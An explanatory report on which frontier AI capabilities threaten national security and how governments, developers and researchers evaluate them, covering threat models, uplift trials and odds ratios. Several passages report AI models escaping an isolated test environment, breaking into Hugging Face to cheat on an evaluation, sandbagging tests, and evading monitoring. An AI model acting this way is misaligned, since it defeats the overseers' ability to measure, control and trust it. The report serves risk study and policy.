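# Which capabilities of frontier AI models most concern national security, and how they are judged

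## What is a national security capability, and who judges it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Governments and AI developers test these models for abilities that could help someone attack a country: breaking into computer systems, making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, or acting outside human control. This testing is new. The British government's evaluators began in November 2023, and President Trump ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability only in June 2026.

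Many of the abilities under test also have protective uses. A programmer who finds an unknown flaw in software can write a patch that closes it, or an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do what an attacker wants. The search for the flaw is the same in both cases. Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, is so good at finding flaws that the company kept its first version from public release for fear of misuse. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cyber agency, was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency was also evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

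A list of impressive skills is therefore a poor guide to which models threaten a country. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, offers a better criterion. It defines a capability as something a model can do, and calls it dangerous when it removes or weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm. A capability is significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or lets them cause it much faster, on a larger scale, more reliably or with less chance of discovery.

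Evaluators call such a path a threat model. It specifies who acts, with what resources, through which steps, and to what outcome. Suppose a criminal gang wants to shut down a regional water utility. It has to get into the network, move from the office computers to the machines that run the pumps, and stay unnoticed long enough to do damage. If the gang is already good at getting in but knows nothing about pump controllers, it would gain a great deal from a model that understands industrial controllers and little from one that writes convincing fraudulent emails.

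### Capability, tendency and safeguards

People arguing about dangerous models often fail to distinguish what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what its safeguards let a user obtain. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a model, such as refusals, filters and access limits. An official who calls a model dangerous and a company that calls it safe can both be right if the official means the model's underlying ability to write exploits and the company means that the public version refuses to write them.

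Government testers want to measure a model's underlying abilities. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). A refusal during a test would hide the ability being tested. It would also be a weak basis for predicting harm, because safeguards can fail while the ability remains.

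Separate tests measure how well the safeguards hold. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, includes results on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as they did for another released six months earlier. The institute's testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested, so even strong safeguards make misuse harder but do not rule it out.

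A model's tendency is how it behaves when nobody has asked for harm. Researchers study this as part of alignment, the degree to which a model behaves as its developers and users intended. CSIS points out that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous because it will obey a malicious user, and that a misaligned model can be too weak to do damage.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, they exploited a previously unknown flaw, moved across systems and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. The episode required both skill and a tendency to cheat, since a weaker model could not have got out and the evaluation did not call for an attack on Hugging Face.

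A model's tendencies can also distort measurements of its capabilities. If a model deliberately underperforms on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, it will look less capable than it is. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but saw no evidence that the models it had tested by late 2025 tried to do so unprompted.

### Four kinds of actor

The actor in a threat model is the person or body that would use the AI model to do harm. CSIS distinguishes a novice, a trained expert, a well-equipped organisation and a state, and compares them using ladders and gates. The rungs of an actor's ladder are its expertise, money, materials, staff, access and authority, and the gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible. Every actor already has some rungs, and states have many. An AI model adds more, and the risk depends on whether they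 are the ones the actor lacks.

The obstacles to building a nuclear weapon are mostly physical. A novice who gets a flawless explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges or uranium, and is hardly any closer to a bomb. A state with a civilian nuclear industry already has facilities and scientists, but may lack the practical knowledge to use them to make a weapon. David Allison and Stephen Herzog argued in a 2025 paper, which CSIS cites, that AI may lower that barrier. A model that is nearly useless to a novice could therefore help such a state a good deal.

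In biology, experts can do more with a model's output than novices can. In an August 2026 study, researchers used genomic language models, which work on DNA sequences instead of text, to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, the viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 viable viruses. The work required expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and long laboratory screening. Scientists with these resources gain a new design tool, but a user who lacks them would have only the sequences.

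A model can help more with hacking, because the whole operation takes place on computers. It can provide most of the steps, or even carry them out unaided. Novices may gain the most in relative terms. An organised criminal group that already has stolen passwords and a way to collect ransoms may lack only a specialist to write the exploit. A state already employs such specialists, so it gains speed and can work on more targets at once.

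For this reason "the model is dangerous" is an unfinished sentence. It needs an actor and an outcome before anyone can test it.

### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, a specified harmful thing. CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor, and the bottleneck, which is the step that stops most actors. They should then measure how the model changes the speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise involved, record which human and physical obstacles remain, and ask whether defenders benefit from the same ability. Most benchmarks measure only whether the model completed a task, not how useful that would be to an attacker.

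The tests come in four usual forms:

- Question sets measure knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute has one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions, on which human experts score 38% and 48% respectively.
- Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and leave it to work through many steps alone, for example in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks.
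- In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand for dangerous help. Staff of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did this to the Claude models for a year in a secure environment, according to Anthropic, and then helped the company to design safeguards.
- Human trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as the internet, and so measure uplift, the improvement in an actor's performance that comes from the model.

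Question sets test what a model knows but reveal very little about whether a person could act on that knowledge. Human trials come closest to measuring this, though nobody can let participants finish building a weapon.

### Who judges

No single body judges all of these capabilities. In the United States, several agencies share the work, and their names and reporting lines changed during 2026.

The developers' main point of contact with the US government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Commerce Department, *Super Intelligence*), and the centre's initials are now CAISSI. Its mandate, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence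 (CAISSI)*, is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

That is a large mandate for a small and unsettled office. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to transfer three of its senior officials. In June, a House committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

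CAISI also chairs the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, through which agencies share specialists and facilities and run joint assessments. Its founding members in November 2024 came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

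The NSA has the final say on AI models' hacking capability. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, the agency's director determines which models are "covered frontier models", meaning models above a classified threshold of cyber capability. Developers can then choose to give the government early access to these models. Because the designation depends only on cyber capability, it would not cover a model that excelled at virology but was poor at hacking. The director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch an error. A separate NSA office, described in the agency's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, protects AI systems from attack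 and theft.

The Department of Energy's *AI* page describes NNSA, the department's nuclear security agency, as the lead evaluator for nuclear and radiological risk. NNSA's formal mandate is less certain than the page suggests. A 2024 presidential memorandum directed the department to develop rapid testing of models for these risks, chiefly through NNSA. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum in June, and the public text of the replacement doesn't assign NNSA this task. Some funding continues through a $28.4 million federal project, described in TMF's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The project is partly meant to fix a shortage of infrastructure that has kept NNSA from evaluating models quickly, and it also funds wildfire monitoring and radiological emergency software.

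Britain has concentrated its testing in the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body founded in 2023. Its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI. It tests safeguards as well as capabilities, and it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

Developers also judge their own models. They know these models better than anyone else, but they earn money by releasing them. Their published safety frameworks set out which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. The leading companies also support a joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *AI-Nuclear Workstream* is developing shared threat models and evaluations for nuclear misuse.

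Independent evaluators have no product to sell. One of them, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a non-profit that measures models by the length of the tasks they can finish alone, counted in the time a human expert would need. The UK government's AI Security Institute has adopted this method for its own hacking tests, so results from those tests are reported in the same unit as METR's.

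## Which capabilities are watched, and what ranks one above another?

Hacking and biological weapons are the most widely watched dangers, each appearing on six of the seven leading lists used to judge frontier models. The exceptions are the presidential order that set up classified testing in the United States, which leaves out biology, and Anthropic's main safety policy, which has no threshold for hacking.

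### Seven lists

Four of the lists come from governments. UK AISI publishes the domains it tests, and CAISI has a mandate from its parent agency. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) has the narrowest list, covering only hacking. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. It names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation of people.

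The other three are company policies. Twelve developers have published such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates "tracked" categories, which the company measures for every major release, from "research" categories, which it does not yet know how to assess well enough. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, sets four capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels".

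| Who watches | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Hacking | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simplified tasks | Yes, as a societal impact |
| CAISI | Yes | Not listed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
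| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not a separate risk | Yes |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Tracked | Research category | Tracked | Research categories | Tracked | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Two thresholds | No threshold | No threshold | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gaps in the company rows are smaller than they look, because OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a second document to satisfy the law. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 for the EU code and California's transparency law. It covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, a year after the company dropped persuasion from its own framework. Anthropic's compliance framework for California also covers cyber offence and nuclear weapons. Both companies do assess these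 dangers, and their voluntary policies add a ranking by showing which dangers each company has chosen to organise its own decisions around.

The American government's rows have gaps because neither CAISI's mandate nor the order mentions loss of control or automated AI research, in which models build better models. In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino urge the White House to add both to CAISI's remit.

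### How the order of concern changed

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined the models that worried the government as those that could make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber operations by finding and exploiting flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The order listed weapons first and treated loss of control as a separate security concern.

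President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump's June 2026 order continues a shift from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks. The new order includes only one of the three dangers in Biden's order.

The companies also began with weapons, especially biological ones. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a threshold for CBRN weapons but none for hacking. It said only that cyber operations "require significant investigation", as the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out at the time. In March 2025 the company added another weapons threshold, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. OpenAI prioritises testing for biological ability over chemical ability,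 reasoning that biological attacks could be more severe.

Developers gave several dangers lower priority in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 it reduced this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had concluded that the capability level it had chosen did not justify those safeguards. When OpenAI revised its list in April 2025, it made autonomous replication a research category because the threat models were not mature enough, and dropped persuasion because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that some outside experts praised the revision's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, raised concerns.

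OpenAI demoted nuclear weapons too, though few harms are worse. It said that bomb builders face large physical barriers, and that a company cannot fully study the danger outside a classified setting because much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Only the first reason affects how likely the harm is, while the second is an argument for having government do the testing. Anthropic's current thresholds also omit nuclear weapons, which its 2025 thresholds covered.

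Hacking became the leading concern in 2026. Rosen and Covino wrote that Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos Preview model "sharpened the case for government action", and they noted reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities. The June order followed. Eight days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, putting cybersecurity first, ahead of biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its Astra model came close to the framework's highest cyber threshold.

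Anthropic's formal list does not yet reflect this. Its August 2026 risk report has no chapter on hacking, yet hacking drove more of the changes in the report than anything else, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. It influenced the rating for misaligned models, the monitoring of internal use, how long Anthropic keeps customer data, and the defences against rivals who train their own models on Claude's output.

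### Eight criteria and two attacks

OpenAI adds a danger to its tracked categories only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible causal path to severe harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe, "net new" (nobody could cause it in that form without frontier AI), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives looser criteria. The company looks mainly for high potential damage combined with high likelihood, then considers whether AI has a clear role, whether history makes the scenario credible, and how much warning there would be.

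Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a regional hospital network and lock its computers for ransom, and a small, well-funded group uses one to engineer a contagious pathogen. Which should worry a government more depends on the criterion used to compare them.

A pathogen ranks far above a hospital cyberattack in severity. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A pathogen could do that much harm, but an attack on one hospital network could not. A campaign against hundreds of networks might, which is why OpenAI's cyber category concerns attacks at scale. California's law has a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A bad hospital attack might meet it. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition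 in line with California's for wider regulation, but its own scaling policy reserves "catastrophic" for the most extreme harms, such as existential threats. This difference may explain why Anthropic includes hacking in its compliance framework but not in its thresholds.

Ranking capabilities by how many actors a model enables gives the opposite order. Many criminal gangs already want to extort money from hospitals, and a model that supplies the missing skills could draw in many more, whereas very few groups want to start a pandemic. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds reflect a similar trade-off between the number of actors and the severity of the harm. One covers known types of weapon and people with no more than an undergraduate science degree, of whom there are millions. The other covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred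 leading specialists. Far fewer people could exploit the second ability, but the harm Anthropic has in mind is at least as bad as COVID-19.

A model's uplift depends on the baseline used to measure it. Gangs extorted money from hospitals long before frontier AI, so only additional or more damaging attacks count as uplift. NIST's guidance on misuse, as CSIS describes it, compares a model with the tools an attacker already has. OpenAI instead uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators compare each model only with the one before, ten small improvements can each look harmless even though together they take a novice most of the way to building a weapon. A fixed baseline catches the accumulated change, but it can also count help that is already widely available as uplift from a new model.

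The hospital attack ranks higher on speed and scale, because a gang can run the same software against many targets at once, while each attempt at a pathogen takes laboratory time. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) judges uplift in real cases of misuse by speed, scale and depth. It concludes that uplift across the whole sequence of an attack is a greater danger than the mass production of exploits, because attackers can move faster through more systems with fewer resources.

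The remaining obstacles are also smaller for the hospital attack. In Carter Musheno's picture of ladders and gates for CSIS, a gate's height shows how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be. The hospital gate is low, and the model can supply most of the missing rungs because the work is digital. The pathogen gate is high, and several of its rungs are physical: materials, equipment, hands-on skill and repeated experiments.

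Governments can block some of those physical steps, for instance by having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences. But the American framework for such screening dates from 2023, and CSIS notes that a revision due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. Ranking biology lower because of its bottlenecks makes sense only if someone maintains them.

A major reason to rank a pathogen above a cyberattack is that its harm is harder to reverse. A hospital can restore its systems from backups, though not the patients who died in the meantime, while nobody can recall a contagious virus. OpenAI's test therefore requires that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. The company tracks AI self-improvement for the same reason, since a sudden and hard-to-follow acceleration might leave no chance to correct mistakes. Anthropic similarly argues that it makes more sense to concentrate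 on prevention when a threat is harder to see coming and respond to in time.

Defenders are better placed in the hospital case, at least for now. CSIS reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage.

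The weak point is the time it takes to install a patch. A software company may fix a flaw in a day, but a small hospital with two computer staff may not apply the fix for months. The June order partly addresses this by asking agencies to give operators such as rural hospitals access to defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate patches. Defence against a new pathogen is slower still because it needs surveillance, vaccines and factories. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine much more than its manufacture and delivery.

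Finally, the hospital attack is much easier to measure than a pandemic, because evaluators can base a cyber range on a hospital's network and count how often an attack succeeds. Nobody can run the equivalent test for a pandemic, so evaluators measure knowledge, written protocols and harmless laboratory work, and infer the rest. Even purely digital abilities can be hard to judge. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research, but said that reaching that conclusion required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

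OpenAI uses measurability to decide which dangers it can track properly, which is reasonable for a testing programme. Using it to set national priorities would be perverse, because measurability depends on how much evaluators know about a danger, not on how great the danger is, and the threats governments understand least would be ranked lower.

### Likelihood against worst case

The hospital attack therefore ranks higher on the number of willing actors, on speed and scale, and on how few obstacles remain. The pathogen ranks higher on severity, irreversibility and the weakness of the defences against it. To rank one above the other overall, someone has to decide how much each factor counts.

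The usual method is to multiply. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of "expected" damage, which is the probability of each harm times its size, added up over all the harms. For a model's marginal risk, the calculation is

(number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success, with the model) − (the same product without it).

As an invented example, suppose that without the model there are 100 attempted cyberattacks a year on hospital networks, 20% succeed, and each success kills five people, for a total of 100 deaths a year. With the model there are 200 attempts and 30% succeed, which makes 300 deaths, so the model adds 200. Suppose also that ten groups a year try to engineer a pandemic that would kill a million people, and that without the model each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The expected toll is again 100 deaths a year. If the model improves the odds to one in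 20,000, the expected toll rises to 500, so the model adds 400 deaths, twice as many as in the hospital example. If it improves them only to one in 80,000, it adds 25.

Changing only one tiny probability reversed the ranking. No experiment can measure that probability, but the hospital figures could be checked against records of real attacks within a year or two.

Ranking by likelihood avoids this problem. With the model, the example has 60 successful hospital attacks a year and, even at the worse odds, one engineered pandemic every 2,000 years, so hospital attacks rank first. Ranking by the worst case also avoids it, and puts the pandemic first because a million deaths outweigh five whatever the odds. Both methods give a firm answer only by ignoring either how severe the harm is or how likely it is.

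Musheno's piece for CSIS leans towards ranking capabilities by likelihood, because cyber threats are becoming real faster than others, while physical barriers still impede biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's test of historical precedent also leans towards likelihood, since it gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.

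Even so, Anthropic's overall choice of threats is based on the worst case. The company argues that focusing on a few extreme risks produces better safeguards than spreading attention across many. OpenAI gives much the same reason for its high bar for severe harm. Under this approach, uncertainty can also raise a threat's ranking. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its best model could not yet help a well-resourced team make novel chemical and biological weapons, but it still rated the risk from such weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty, one level above the "very low" it gave its other three threats.

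In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that Anthropic still leaves hacking out of its core threats. He understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice.

Anthropic's own reasoning about another threat supports him. Sabotage by a misaligned model need not kill anyone directly, but the company ranks it near the top because it could make later catastrophes more likely. If sabotage raised the chance of a global catastrophe by half, its expected harm would be about half that of the catastrophe. The same logic supports counting the indirect harm from hacking. A skilled attacker could steal a model's weights, the files that contain its trained abilities, and run it without safeguards. OpenAI's framework makes a similar point about a model that could both hack and act on its own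 over long periods. Such a model might get past the company's monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk.

Biology remains as serious a danger as before. There is a case for putting hacking first in 2026, because evidence shows that models have the ability and that people are using it, but biology may still belong near the top because of the harm a single successful attack would do. An official deciding where to send scarce testers this month has good reason to put hacking first, but one planning vaccine capacity for the next decade should go by the harm a biological attack would do.

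### How analysts outside government frame the question

All of these criteria judge a model by what someone could do with it, but some security analysts start from the balance between states. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research institute, did so in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They list five problems that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks, might create: a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to respond; a broad shift in the balance of power, for example through faster economic growth; non-experts who can develop weapons of mass destruction; artificial entities that act with their own agency; and instability, as states race for the technology or fear that a rival will get it first.

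Two of the five problems, empowered non-experts and artificial agency, closely match items on the official lists. The wonder weapon overlaps with hacking, but it concerns what a powerful state could do to another, while most company thresholds focus on criminals, terrorists and small teams. The closest match to the shift in power is Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which mentions "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The fifth problem is that a government might start a dangerous race because it believes, even falsely, that a rival's model is about to become decisive. No capability test can detect this.

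Mitre and Predd do not rank the five problems. They want governments to judge any strategy against all of them, because a measure that eases one may worsen another. For example, a crash programme to reach artificial general intelligence first might guard against a rival's wonder weapon but increase instability.

Rosen and Covino also consider timing. They put China's AI companies seven to eight months behind the American frontier and treat it as only a matter of time before adversaries have models as capable as Mythos. On this view, the urgency of a capability depends partly on how soon a hostile state will have it, whatever safeguards American companies put on their own products. They therefore want the intelligence agencies to track foreign computing power, research and talent, and to agree in advance which warning signs should trigger a response, such as tighter export controls. They also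 warn that existing testing agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. Developers often use their most capable models internally first, so the government may have no test results for them.

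## What is uplift, and how is it measured?

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would have otherwise. When 30 out of 100 people complete a task with a model's help, the uplift is large if only two would have completed it with a search engine, and zero if 30 would have completed it without the model.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while UK AISI ties it to what bad actors could do. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which involves no human user. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer because it implies that AI helps, while some studies find that people do no better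 with it.

### From uplift to marginal risk

Uplift describes one kind of user attempting one task. The formula for marginal risk given earlier also counts attempts and harm. To cover several groups of actors, add up the results for each group. If the number of attempts stays the same, this becomes

marginal risk = the sum, over all groups of actors, of (attempts × change in the chance of success × harm per success)

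As an invented example, suppose 1,000 novices and 10 experts attempt the same attack in a year. A model raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1% and an expert's from 5% to 15%. Expected successes rise from 0.1 to 1.0 among the novices, a gain of 0.9, and from 0.5 to 1.5 among the experts, a gain of 1.0. A tenfold uplift for novices and a threefold uplift for experts therefore add nearly the same risk, provided each success does equal harm.

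*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) points out that a model may also increase the number of attempts. If the model in the example attracts another 1,000 novices, 2,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 2.0 and the novices' gain is 1.9 instead of 0.9. Experiments can't measure this effect because the researchers decide how many people attempt the task.

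Analysts have to estimate the number of attempts and the harm in other ways. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses scenarios that pair a level of attacker with a target and a method, such as ransomware against a small business. It estimates the risk of each scenario twice, first without significant use of AI and then with every attacker using AI fully, and takes the difference. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) draws its starting estimates from historical attack rates, incident reports and expert judgement. Loss of control over AI has to be estimated differently because there is no "without AI" case to subtract.

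### How a randomised trial works

A randomised controlled trial is the most direct way to measure a change in the chance of success. Researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group with access to the model or a control group with only the internet. Any differences in talent and motivation between the groups are then due to chance, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the model.

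*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that stand in for the skills needed to make a virus. The 77 in the treatment group could use the leading models of the time, with safety filters off. The researchers blocked AI tools for the other 76, including the AI summaries in search results. Everyone took the same four-hour course in using AI beforehand, because a powerful model can seem useless to someone who has never used one.

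Two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups' work together before passing it on, so the assessors did not know who had used a model. This blinding stops assessors from favouring the result they expect. Participants can't be blinded, because they know whether they are using a chatbot, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. The researchers also registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

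A trial also needs enough people. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group to complete the core tasks. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and only nine participants in the whole trial completed them. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completion, so the lack of a significant difference was weak evidence that the models gave no help.

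Researchers can get more usable data by asking participants for plans instead of laboratory work. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) recruited 527 non-experts for *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and divided them into three groups. The first group planned an attack using only the internet, then revised the plan with a model. The second used only the internet throughout, and the third had the model from the start. This design lets researchers measure how much a model helps people create a plan separately from how much it helps them improve one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved a model.

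Gupta and colleagues defined "material" uplift in advance. On at least one measure of quality, both new and revised plans had to show a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of the scoring scale. The size requirement matters because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large study. Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans is more questionable, since a model that helped people greatly but only with new plans would not meet the definition. The bigger limitation is that nobody carried out the plans, so experts had to guess their chances of success.

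AI trials also have difficulties that drug trials mostly avoid. A patient in a control group can rarely get hold of an experimental drug, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four of the 76 control participants in Hong and colleagues' trial admitted to occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. The treatment can also change partway through. Two new models came out during that trial, and the treatment group received both, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

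Researchers disagree about how much statistical proof to demand. For new claims, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tightens the usual threshold from 5% to 0.5%, meaning that a result as strong as the one observed should occur less than 0.5% of the time if the model made no difference. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe how AI changes what people do.

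Description is useful for designing safeguards, but a company that has promised stronger safeguards above a threshold needs to know whether its model has crossed that threshold. The stricter standard reduces false alarms, but unless the trial is larger, it also makes a real effect easier to miss, which is usually the worse mistake in a safety test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, recommends that researchers state what their sample had the statistical power to detect.

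### Why an odds ratio misleads

Trials often report results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. A 10% chance of success means odds of 10 to 90, or about 0.11. An odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's.

In one study by the UK AI Security Institute, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models made success "almost five times more likely". That would be roughly right only if success was rare without the model, and the institute's summary doesn't give the control group's success rate. The same odds ratio is compatible with very different results:

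| Success rate without the model | Success rate with 4.7 times the odds | How many times more likely | Extra successes per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 4.4 | 7 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

The 34% chance in the second row comes from multiplying odds of 0.11 by 4.7, which gives odds of 0.52, and then dividing 0.52 by 1.52 to turn the odds into a chance.

The formula for marginal risk uses the extra successes in the last column, which grow as the "times more likely" figure shrinks. The institute's estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds, so a 10% success rate could rise to anything from 24% to 47%. Judging risk from such a result requires both groups' success rates as well as the ratio.

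### Cheaper substitutes

Trials are slow. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. Repeating the experiment with a newer model would mean recruiting new people. Evaluators therefore rely heavily on tests without human users.

Question sets are the easiest to repeat, because a computer can put the same questions to every new model. But they don't test how people use the models. Experts write the questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with access to models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

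Comparing a model with human experts makes its score easier to interpret, but doesn't show what an attacker could do without the model. In Gupta and colleagues' study, for example, expert reviewers rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction, depending on the type of weapon, as equal to an expert's or better. Yet the study found material uplift over the internet only for radiological weapons.

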